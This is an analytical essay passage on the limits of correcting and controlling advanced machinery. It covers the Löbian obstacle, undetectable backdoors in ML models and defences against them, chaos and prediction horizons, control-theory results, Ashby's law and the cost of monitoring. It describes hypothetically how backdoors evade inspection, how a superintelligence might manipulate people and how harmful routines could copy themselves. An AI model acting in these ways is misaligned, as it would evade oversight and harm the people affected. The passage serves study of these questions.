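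Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To justify building the successor, it has to prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can prove S. An AI that proved the general principle could therefore prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones, so it can't rely on such a proof to justify the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and named it the *Löbian obstacle*.

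The AI could give its successor a weaker formal system, which T may be able to prove sound. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which an endless line of agents avoids this decline, and adds another solution. It also mentions simpler remedies, such as letting the successor help with proofs but not act, or restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two logics that stay consistent.

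The obstacle matters when an AI gives its successor general permission to act on the successor's own proofs. Proof-carrying code avoids this because the checker doesn't depend on the author's reasoning being sound. A successor could be far cleverer than its predecessor, as long as each change it proposes passes the same small checker. Replacing the checker with a more powerful one is harder, and engineers then have to rely on reasons from outside the machine, as they do for the trusted part of an integrity check.

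Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws a much stronger conclusion, combining Löb's theorem with undecidability and other limits to argue that complete control of a superintelligent AI is impossible. Complete control here means predicting everything the AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. But a program can meet a safety requirement without being fully predictable. Nobody can predict how long the gripping routine will run, yet its power provably stays below the limit. Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving its own soundness in general, but the system can still prove a particular fact about a particular program. Haider recommends risk management instead of complete control, which is sensible whether or not the impossibility argument holds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the Löbian obstacle as limiting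 self-improvement without ruling it out.

An AI that relies on probabilities instead of proofs escapes Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for this case. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that later self when given the chance. In the simplest result, the agent chooses a plan for every situation before it begins. Any plan that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself.

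Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They also consider an agent that decides one situation at a time, but their first proof for it assumes that its separate decisions already fit together well, which is close to assuming what they want to prove. They say that such theorems are far from practical use. Even a finished theorem would show only that an agent keeps its properties, which could include harmful goals.

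### What a specification can cover

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In the warehouse, engineers could prove that the software sends the wheels a stop command whenever a sensor reports someone within a metre. But they would have to assume that the sensor detects a person in dark clothing, because that depends on the camera and the lighting and cannot be proved from the software alone. If nobody specifies that people should be able to use the aisle, no proof will cover that requirement.

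*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that proves things about the world has to start with probabilities for what the world is like, and that because these probabilities are arbitrary, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good objection to a Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful in the real world. It is weaker against the proof about motor power, which concerns the program's own commands, although even that proof assumes that the chip works correctly and the motor responds to commands as expected.

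Haider also suggests that moral judgement may be impossible to codify. People disagree about what a self-driving car should do when it can save pedestrians only by endangering its passengers, and no list of rules anticipates every such case. Engineers can still specify many important limits without settling moral philosophy, such as those on speed, force and temperature, or on which files a program may alter.

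Some narrow specifications are directly relevant to selection. If engineers prove that a robot's routine can't write to another robot's program storage, then the routine can't copy itself by that route, whatever else it has learned to do. The proof would also have to cover the central computer, which copies the fastest robot's software to the others. Ellen's scenario is harder to cover because factories would spread variants by making more of some parts than others, so a specification would have to describe what controls the machinery's output.

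Proofs are hard to apply to large neural networks because their behaviour comes from billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to state most of what they have learned in a form a proof could use. Engineers can instead put a small proven program between the network and the motors to cap the power, however much the network requests. This protects only against dangers the small program can detect. It would always enforce the metre of clearance but would not detect the empty aisle.

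The labor required used to be a strong objection to formal proof. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for one small operating system kernel. AI has greatly weakened that objection. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* says that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* says that dozens of AI agents directed by company staff finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

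These proofs are in mathematics, but if AI can also write proofs about software, a gate that requires them could let through many more of the good changes, with less delay for each. The specification is now the larger obstacle. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for machinery to remain safe for the people living around it. An AI could draft one, but somebody would still have to judge whether the draft matched what people want.

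### Removing faults that nobody has found

Some faults may be impossible to find by inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a secret response to specially altered inputs, that no feasible test will detect if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Some of these backdoors survive even further training. Ellen cites undetectable backdoors as evidence that correction fails at the neural network layer. They do limit inspection, but like Thompson's compiler, they take a skilled person to design.

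Removing a fault doesn't always require finding it. Cohen noted that deleting every file written after a certain date removes any virus that started since then, but also everything useful from that period. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more selective method for models. They compare it to washing hands, which removes any germs and is harmless when there are none.

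The method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, wrapping round like a car's odometer, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 85, the owner picks a random number, say 412,906. The program adds it to 37, which gives 412,943, and subtracts it from 85, which wraps round to 587,179. Adding those two results gives 1,000,122, which wraps round to 122. This is the right answer, and the program got it without adding 37 and 85 directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the owner makes 101 attempts with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong about 1% of the time.

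A similar trick can defeat a backdoor that affects only a few inputs. Suppose the right gripping force is 20 newtons per kilogram, and a hidden fault makes the model answer 0 for a parcel of exactly 7 kilograms. The operator can ask about 12 kilograms and 5 kilograms instead, get 240 and 100, and subtract to find the correct answer, 140 newtons. The operator can repeat this with other random pairs in case one of them also triggers a fault.

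This works because the operator knows that force is proportional to weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of the method work for tasks where the right answers lie close to a linear formula, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. These are assumptions about the task, so an attacker who controls only the model can't make them false. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might work on real models, but nobody has a formula of this kind for most of what a large model does.

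The method also assumes that the model is right on most inputs. The method could remove a fault that appears only for 7-kilogram parcels, but not the shortcut through the aisle, because the robots take it every day.

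## Chaos, measurement limits and control

A proof about the warehouse robots' software doesn't cover everything the robots' actions go on to cause. That also depends on the floor, the air and the people in the building, and nobody can measure all of those exactly. One of the main arguments that correction can't keep up starts from this gap:

1. Every sensor has limited precision, so a machine never knows the exact state of its surroundings.
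2. Some of those surroundings are chaotic, which means that differences too small to measure grow exponentially.
3. So the machine can't foresee some effects of its own actions, however intelligent it is.
4. So it can't correct those effects.

Petillo adds in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that noise affects a machine's actuators as well as its sensors, and that errors grow as the machine affects more of the world and gains more interacting parts.

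The argument is sound through step 3. Step 4 doesn't follow, because a controller can respond to an unforeseen effect once it appears. Whether the controller can respond in time is a separate question, which has an exact answer in control theory for some simple systems.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

If two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance *δ* apart, the distance grows on average as *δe*^(*λt*), where *t* is time and *λ* is a growth rate called the *Lyapunov exponent*. A system has one exponent for each direction in which it can vary, and the largest one sets the limit on prediction. A system is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and it stays within a limited range of states.

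A prediction fails once the distance reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting *δe*^(*λT*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*).

If *λ* is 1 per day and the sensor's error is a millionth of the tolerated error, *T* is ln(1,000,000), or about 14 days. Making the sensor a thousand times more accurate adds only ln(1,000), or about 7 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

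AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, published several pieces in 2023 on chaos as a limit on superintelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon for a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 cm and separated by gaps of 5 cm. If the ball hits a bumper slightly to one side of the expected point, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference, and the ball drifts further off course on its way to the next bumper. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2, or 5.

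Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's measured position by five, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, enough for the ball to miss a bumper it was predicted to hit. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position much more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would allow predictions of about six bounces, and improving its accuracy to the width of an atom would only double that number.

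The formula may overestimate how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, but errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds faster still. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) considers a computer model that forecasts storms well for seven days. Making its grid twice as fine adds only three and a half days, because errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast. Doubling the fineness again adds half as much, and the total never passes 14 days, however fine the grid. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed this kind of limit in 1969. Palmer notes that nobody knows whether it follows rigorously from the equations of fluid flow.

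Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that in some domains no amount of intelligence can improve predictions beyond a certain limit. That limit would also apply to a hostile machine. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time (the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor) typically below a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't plan a manipulation by simulating in detail what a particular person will think next week. It might not need to, because, as a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out, ordinary people manipulate one another without such simulations.

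AI Impacts acknowledges important exceptions to this conclusion. The statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details aren't, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant to what they care about, or control it. It also suggests that almost any planner would want less chaos around it, because plans work better in predictable surroundings. Less chaos would help a machine stay in control, but people might not like living in surroundings simplified for that purpose.

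*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. People plan by finding regularities in the world. Chaos would stop a superintelligence from planning much better than people only if they had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and nobody has shown that.

### Holding something nobody can predict

The best pinball players can keep a ball in play for days, according to the writer Gwern, whom a reviewer quotes in the forum discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the board. Gwern objected that chaos therefore doesn't put a ceiling on skill, because players can avoid the unpredictable bounces. Gwern also argued that fast reactions, good predictions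 and strong interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds, but simple, very fast controllers hold it in place.

The *data-rate theorem*, a family of results in control theory, gives the minimum information a controller needs to do this. Suppose an unstable quantity is multiplied by *a* at every step unless something corrects it. A controller can keep it within bounds only if it receives more than log₂|*a*| bits of information per step. If *a* is 2, the threshold is one bit. The range of possible values doubles in width at each step, and one bit, such as whether the value is in the left or right half, cuts the range back to its previous width. Random disturbances widen the range a little more, so exactly one bit isn't enough.

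*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a controller receives one message per step from a fixed list, the minimum number of messages the list must contain to stabilize the system is the smallest whole number greater than *a*. If *a* is 2, the list needs three messages.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a tall stack of boxes. The stack's lean doubles every tenth of a second, knocks can add as much as 1 mm in that time, and the stack falls if it leans more than 30 mm. Even if the robot measured the lean to within 0.1 mm, it couldn't predict whether an uncorrected stack would still be standing half a second later.

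Now suppose a crude sensor reports ten times a second whether the stack is in the left, middle or right third of its possible range. The robot moves to cancel the lean at the centre of that third. If the lean was within *C* mm of upright, at most *C*/3 mm remains after the correction. That remainder doubles and a knock adds 1 mm, so the new limit is 2*C*/3 + 1. Starting from 21 mm, the limit falls to 15, then 11, then 8.3, and settles at 3. The robot can therefore keep the stack within about 3 mm of upright indefinitely, although it can't predict the lean for even one second. If the sensor could distinguish only left from right, the limit would be *C* + 1, growing by 1 mm at every step, and the stack could eventually fall.

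Over short times, small errors in a chaotic system grow in the same way as those in a leaning stack, which is unstable but not chaotic. At *λ* = 1 per day, an error is multiplied by *e* each day, so holding the system close to a chosen steady state requires at least log₂ *e*, or about 1.44, bits of information a day. In linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, the same formula also gives the minimum for keeping the system within a region and for bringing it back from far away. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that these three tasks are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones.

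With several unstable quantities, the minimum total rate is the sum of their individual minimum rates. Over a noisy connection, each quantity also needs its own reliable stream of messages, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. The totals are still small. If a billion quantities around the world each doubled every hour, the minimum would be a billion bits an hour, or about 280,000 bits a second, roughly what a phone uses to stream music. A controller is therefore unlikely to fail because it needs too much information. It is much harder to know which billion quantities to measure and to have a way to act on each of them.

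Engineers can stabilize some unstable systems without measuring them, by changing the systems themselves. An upside-down pendulum normally falls, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, even if nothing measures the pendulum's position. For a 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm up and 1 cm down, about 32 vibrations a second are enough.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

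In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke at the University of Maryland published a method for controlling chaos that uses its sensitivity to small changes. A chaotic system keeps passing close to steady states and repeating cycles, but it doesn't settle into any of them because they are all unstable. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small adjustment at every step to send the system towards it.

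A standard model of an insect population illustrates the method. If *x* is this generation's population, as a fraction of the largest possible, the next generation's is *rx*(1 − *x*), where *r* depends on how fast the insects breed. At *r* = 3.9 the population varies chaotically, but if it were exactly 1 − 1/3.9 (about 0.7436), it would stay at that value forever.

Near that level, the model multiplies any departure by about −1.9 each generation, so the population lands on the other side of the level, nearly twice as far away. If the population is now 0.7486, which is 0.005 too high, the departures over the next four generations are −0.010, +0.018, −0.035 and +0.062 without intervention. A manager could adjust the food supply to change *r* for one generation. Raising *r* by a small amount *s* raises the next population by about 0.19*s*. To cancel the expected departure of −0.0095, 0.19*s*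 must equal 0.0095, so *s* is about 0.05. That changes the breeding rate by just over 1% and brings the next population to 0.7434, less than 0.0003 from the target, so later adjustments are smaller.

If the manager never changes *r* by more than 0.05, the method works only when the population is within about 0.005 of the target. The population may take about a hundred generations to come that close by chance, and a large enough disturbance would push it out again. The manager needs to know the target level, how fast departures grow near it and how a small change in *r* affects the population. Past records can supply all three without a full theory of the insects.

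The method soon worked in the laboratory, first on a vibrating magnetic ribbon. *Controlling Chaos*, a review of such experiments in Physics Today, concludes that where chaos is unavoidable, people can often control it to get the results they want. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems" for this reason. Another replied that the term is accurate only while the steering continues, because a chaotic system stops following its intended path once the controller loses contact with it.

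### What the controller has to have

These results refute step 4 as a general rule, but their controllers have advantages that a machine managing its effects on the whole world might lack. They have a defined target state, a usable model of what happens near that state, and actuators that reach the thing that is going wrong, and they act before the error has grown too large.

Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay doesn't change how many messages the controller needs, but multiplies the remaining error by *a* for every step of delay. In the stack example, where new knocks also arrive during the wait, the worst-case lean is 3 mm with no delay, 7 mm with one step, 15 mm with two and 31 mm with three. A robot that reacts three-tenths of a second late may therefore drop the stack, and a perfect sensor would allow only one more tenth of a second of delay.

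How much a delay matters depends on how fast the error grows, as it did for harmful copies that spread before anyone noticed them. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) uses the fact that a short stick is harder to balance on a fingertip than a long one. If most of the weight is at the top, the lean of a one-metre stick grows exponentially at a rate of about 3 per second, and that of a 10 cm stick at about 10 per second. In the fifth of a second that a person takes to react, an error roughly doubles on the long stick but grows sevenfold on the short one. Coarse information makes this worse. In an experiment reported in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019), the errors caused by added delay and by coarser signals added up.

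The controller must also be able to counteract the disturbances that a chaotic system amplifies. AI Impacts argues that this takes inputs of the same kind as the disturbances, delivered faster than they grow. If a brain amplified the random motion of its own atoms, an outside controller would need to make atom-sized corrections inside it, so the brain would be uncontrollable as well as unpredictable. If the brain amplified only disturbances at some larger scale, such as the firing of whole neurons, the atomic disturbances would average out and the controller could ignore them.

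An actuator that reaches the fault may still be too unreliable to correct it. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) defines a limit, in bits, on how fast a controller can remove uncertainty when its actions have random strength. The controller can stabilize an unstable quantity only if this capacity exceeds the logarithm of the quantity's growth factor. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step, and the strength of each correction varies randomly around its intended value. No strategy can keep the average squared error finite unless the standard deviation of that strength is below about 58% of its mean. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) proves that a limit also exists when the random factor affects the sensor's readings instead.

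Like von Neumann's threshold for unreliable gates, these limits depend on properties of particular parts that engineers can measure and often improve. To support step 5 of Petillo's summary, someone would have to show that some lethal effect of machinery is beyond such a limit and cannot be brought within it.

The standard theorems also assume that the controller knows the growth rate. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) drops this assumption and gives a strategy that changes over time to stabilize a quantity with an unpredictable growth rate. A wrong model is more dangerous than an uncertain one. Palmer describes a test in which researchers made the initial errors in weather forecasts a thousand times smaller. In conventional models, which calculate the physics, the errors grew quickly, as they should. In an AI model trained on past weather, they barely grew at all,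 because the training data contained nothing that small. A machine that relied on such a model would greatly overestimate how long its forecasts would stay accurate.

Damage can also change which information a controller needs. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, simulated a four-limbed walker, trained it without any faults, and then disabled a limb. The walker ended up an average of 1.50 units off its route when each limb received force readings from the other three, and 2.19 units off when each limb received only its own. The two designs did about equally well when all the limbs worked and only a weak central signal failed. Because the extra connections helped mainly when a limb was disabled, a designer who had not anticipated that failure could easily leave them out.

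Feedback is least useful when nobody has chosen the right target, because a fast, accurate controller with the wrong target will reliably keep the warehouse in the wrong state. A stack of boxes should obviously stay upright, but nobody specified whether people should be able to use the aisle that the robots now cut through. Dubnov notes that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path.

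### Gas molecules and orbiting bodies

Petillo contrasts a gas, where small errors cancel, with three bodies orbiting one another, where they compound. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls a world like the gas complicated and one like the orbits complex, and suggests an AI could control only the complicated one. Josh, in *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, sees a similar divide behind many disputes about advanced AI. One side thinks its impact will be like chaos theory, with the far future depending on small changes made now, and the other thinks it will be like statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles.

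However, the gas is by far the more chaotic of Petillo's two examples. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies small differences in its path, so nobody could predict where it will be even a millionth of a second later. The pressure is still predictable because it averages a huge number of nearly independent motions. Random variations in such an average shrink with the square root of the number of molecules, and in a litre of air they are less than one part in 100 billion.

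Orbits are often predictable for a very long time and easy to control. The inner planets move chaotically, but errors in their positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of *e*, so an error of one metre would take over 100 million years to grow to the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

A three-body system can be much less stable than this and still be controllable. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point 1.5 million km from the Earth where the gravity of the Earth and the Sun balances its motion. The balance is unstable, so small errors grow by a factor of *e* in about 23 days. An uncorrected error of 1 km would carry the telescope away within a year. Engineers prevent this by briefly firing the telescope's thrusters about every three weeks, changing its speed by only a few metres per second in total over a year. In the 1980s NASA used the same sensitivity to send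 an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

Most effects of machinery on its surroundings have something in common with both the gas and the orbits, so the contrast between the two doesn't separate what a machine could control from what it couldn't. It is more useful to ask which features of an effect remain predictable, and whether those are the features that could kill people.

| Effect of machinery | Fairly predictable | Hard to predict |
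|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Average warming for a given use of energy | The weather on a particular day next month |
| A poisonous gas that stays in the air | Average concentration once it has mixed | Where the plume drifts at first |
| A harmful routine that copies itself | Growth in the number of copies once there are many | Which routine arises, and when |
| Pollution of a lake | The amount of pollutant added | The exact level at which the lake's ecosystem collapses |

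Waste heat is one danger that can be predicted despite chaos. If machines used a hundred times as much energy as people do today, they would release about 4 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which would have about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. This calculation doesn't require a weather forecast, and thermometers would detect the warming long before it made the planet uninhabitable. Temperature and the composition of the air are averages over vast numbers of molecules, so chaos doesn't hide changes in them, though the machines would still have to act on the readings.

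Averaging, like voting among redundant copies, works only if the errors are largely independent. If 10,000 robots each release an amount of solvent that is randomly wrong by 10 grams, the average release will be wrong by only about 0.1 grams. But if a software update makes every robot release 10 grams too much, the average will also be 10 grams too high. Averaging therefore reduces error less among machines that share designs and software than among the same number of unrelated machines.

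Selection interferes with averaging more seriously, because an unusual routine that gets itself copied becomes more common, whereas a fast molecule in a gas soon loses its extra speed in collisions. This supports Petillo's worry about errors that compound, but it isn't chaos, since the number of copies can grow at a steady, measurable rate.

Systems that can settle into more than one state support the original argument better. A clear, shallow lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby fields for years with little visible change, then turn murky within a season. It may stay murky until the fertiliser falls far below the level at which the change began. A small, unmeasured difference can decide whether the lake turns murky this year, and removing the latest addition of fertiliser won't then clear it. A controller can still protect the lake without predicting when it will change, by keeping the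 fertiliser well below any level that might trigger the change, but it has to know that such a level exists.

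## Ashby's law and the cost of monitoring

Keeping a lake clear requires measuring the fertiliser and having a way to reduce it. Machinery spread across the world could cause trouble in a vast number of ways, and proponents of step five doubt that any controller could watch for all of them and have a remedy ready for each. The best-known mathematics on this question is the *law of requisite variety*, from British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a regulator can hold outcomes within a target range only if it has enough distinct responses.

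### Eight arrivals and four turns

Suppose parcels reach a packing robot facing any of eight directions, and the robot should make them all face forwards before sending them on. It can leave a parcel alone or turn it anticlockwise by 45, 90 or 135 degrees. The table shows each parcel's final direction, measured clockwise from forwards, with the robot's best choices in bold.

| Parcel arrives at | No turn | Turn 45° | Turn 90° | Turn 135° |
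|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | **0°** | 315° | 270° | 225° |
| 45° | 45° | **0°** | 315° | 270° |
| 90° | 90° | 45° | **0°** | 315° |
| 135° | 135° | 90° | 45° | **0°** |
| 180° | **180°** | 135° | 90° | 45° |
| 225° | 225° | **180°** | 135° | 90° |
| 270° | 270° | 225° | **180°** | 135° |
| 315° | 315° | 270° | 225° | **180°** |

The robot can make every parcel face either forwards or backwards, but it can't make them all face forwards. The same turn never brings two different arrivals to the same direction, so the robot needs a different turn for each arrival it brings to a given outcome. With four turns, it can bring at most four arrivals to any one outcome, so eight arrivals leave at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes.

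In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, if no response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. Ashby calls the number of possibilities *variety* and usually measures it as a logarithm. In bits, the parcels have a variety of 3 and the robot's turns have a variety of 2, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3 − 2 = 1. This limit applies to any machine, because it follows from how the table of outcomes can be filled in.

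A second form of the law takes account of how often each disturbance occurs. It uses *entropy*, written *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to identify which possibility has occurred. If *D* is the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, then under a matching condition on the table

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*),

where *H*(*R*|*D*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. If the robot always gives the same response to the same arrival, that term is zero, and the bound is again 3 − 2 = 1 bit when all the arrivals and all four turns are equally common. If the robot picks its turns at random, *H*(*R*|*D*) equals *H*(*R*), the two cancel, and the parcels leave as disordered as they came. Extra responses help only if the robot matches them to what has happened.

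The capacity of the channel that informs a regulator therefore limits how well it can regulate. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million that the enemy can produce. By this count, complete regulation is impossible. Yet generals with much worse information have won battles, because most manoeuvres don't need a separate response.

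### What a bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a similar limit from physics. A controller that acts without looking can reduce a system's entropy by some maximum amount, Δ*H*(open). If it measures the system first, the most it can achieve is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*,

where *I* is the number of bits that the measurement supplies about the system's state. Each bit of information buys at most one extra bit of order.

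Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without reading the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty. If it reads the switch first, it can make sure the switch ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is wrong 11% of the time supplies only half a bit of information. The switch then ends up on 11% of the time, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty.

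Touchette and Lloyd also applied the bound to the insect-population model from the previous section and found a minimum like the one the data-rate theorem gives. Their bound covers a single action, while *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) calculates the entropy reduction over repeated actions.

The first term on the right matters more for this dispute than the second. Suppose the controller also has a button that turns the switch off whatever its position. It can then remove the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring anything. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because the lost uncertainty has to reappear elsewhere, usually as heat. At room temperature, erasing 10²⁰ bits a second has to release only about 0.3 watts of heat.

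Factories routinely use dissipative actions. A vibrating feeder needs no sensor to line up screws, because it lets through the ones that happen to lie the right way and drops the rest back into the bowl for another pass. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blow and bite, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch every move. Ellen's five-stage loop describes the fencer's kind of defence, but much safety engineering, such as walls, fuses and filters, works like the shell.

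### Does a controller need a model?

Ellen's loop includes a stage at which the controller builds a representation of its environment, and Ellen doubts that a machine could represent something so complex. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem that a regulator must model its system if it is both successful and as simple as possible. This seems to turn Ellen's doubt into a proof, because if control requires a model of the world and no machine can model the world, then no machine can control it. Ellen has cited the theorem as showing a limit on how well a system can represent a more complex system around it.

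The theorem itself is much more modest. A system is in some state *S*, the regulator picks a response *R*, and the two together fix an outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby define success as making the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever of the two outcomes is already more common. So the best regulator never mixes responses with different outcomes.
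2. It might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but this serves no purpose. The simplest version always picks the same one.

The response is therefore a fixed function of the system's state, which is all "model" means here. In an example from *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the system has three equally likely states. One regulator always produces the usual outcome in two of them and chooses its response by coin toss in the third, so it produces that outcome five times in six, and the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the better response reduces the entropy to zero.

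A function of the state can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens may count as a model of its surroundings. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which no real controller does. It also measures success by low entropy, so a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C) scores perfectly. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, called their paper's title and summary "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

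*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator does have to contain a model. Suppose the warehouse's controller reads its sensors in the morning, must compress the readings into the shortest adequate summary, and receives the decision it must make only in the afternoon. If the only possible decision is whether to open a vent, one bit is enough. If the possible decisions are so varied that any difference in what the readings implied about the building would matter to at least one of them, the shortest adequate summary is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the building's state given those readings, which is a model in the ordinary sense. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends one of Wentworth's weaker versions to outcomes that are partly random.

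*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a different repair, which keeps the claim about *every* good regulator but changes what it means to have a model. If a regulator such as a thermostat succeeds in keeping a room between 19°C and 25°C, there is a set of acceptable combinations of thermostat state and room state that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can use this set to interpret each state of the thermostat as a belief about the room. When the heater is on, for example, the "belief" is that the room is in one of the states paired with "on" in the set. The paper proves that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently with the sensor readings.

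However, the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs have to change with the clues. Their theorem therefore sets no minimum for how much a regulator has to represent.

The more different decisions a controller may face, the more of a model it needs. A controller that enforces a few fixed limits can be more like a thermostat than a detective. If Ellen is right that people depend on innumerable subtle conditions, each needing its own decision, the controller is closer to Wentworth's case, and the world's complexity is a much bigger problem for it.

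### Watching one part takes many

Ellen's own argument about the cost of control is called the *inequality of monitoring*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Any piece of code running on hardware has many small physical effects on what surrounds it.
2. Working out those effects, even approximately, takes many other pieces of code.
3. Those pieces have effects too, so watching them takes still more.
4. As the machine grows, the possible interactions among its parts and surroundings grow faster than the number of parts, so a bigger machine is *worse* at tracking itself.

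Ellen concludes that it is logically inconsistent to expect a machine to detect and correct all the side effects of its own computation. This is convincing as long as the claim is about all side effects. A complete record of everything a part does would be far larger than the part itself, so this is the case in the earlier calculation where a tower of checkers fails.

Monitoring for a particular harm can take much less effort. One smoke detector covers thousands of components, because a fire in any of them makes smoke. Sampling also reduces the effort. An inspector who examines 300 robots at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one with a fault that affects 1% of them, whether the company owns ten thousand robots or ten million. But if the fault affects one robot in a million, the same chance of finding it requires about 3 million inspections. Sampling therefore doesn't detect a multiplying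 variant until it has become fairly common, which may be too late.

The arithmetic behind step 4 is right. A thousand robots form 499,500 pairs. One more robot adds a thousand pairs and doubles the number of possible groups, which is already about 10³⁰¹. If the operator doubles both the robots and the monitors, each monitor has about twice as many pairs to cover.

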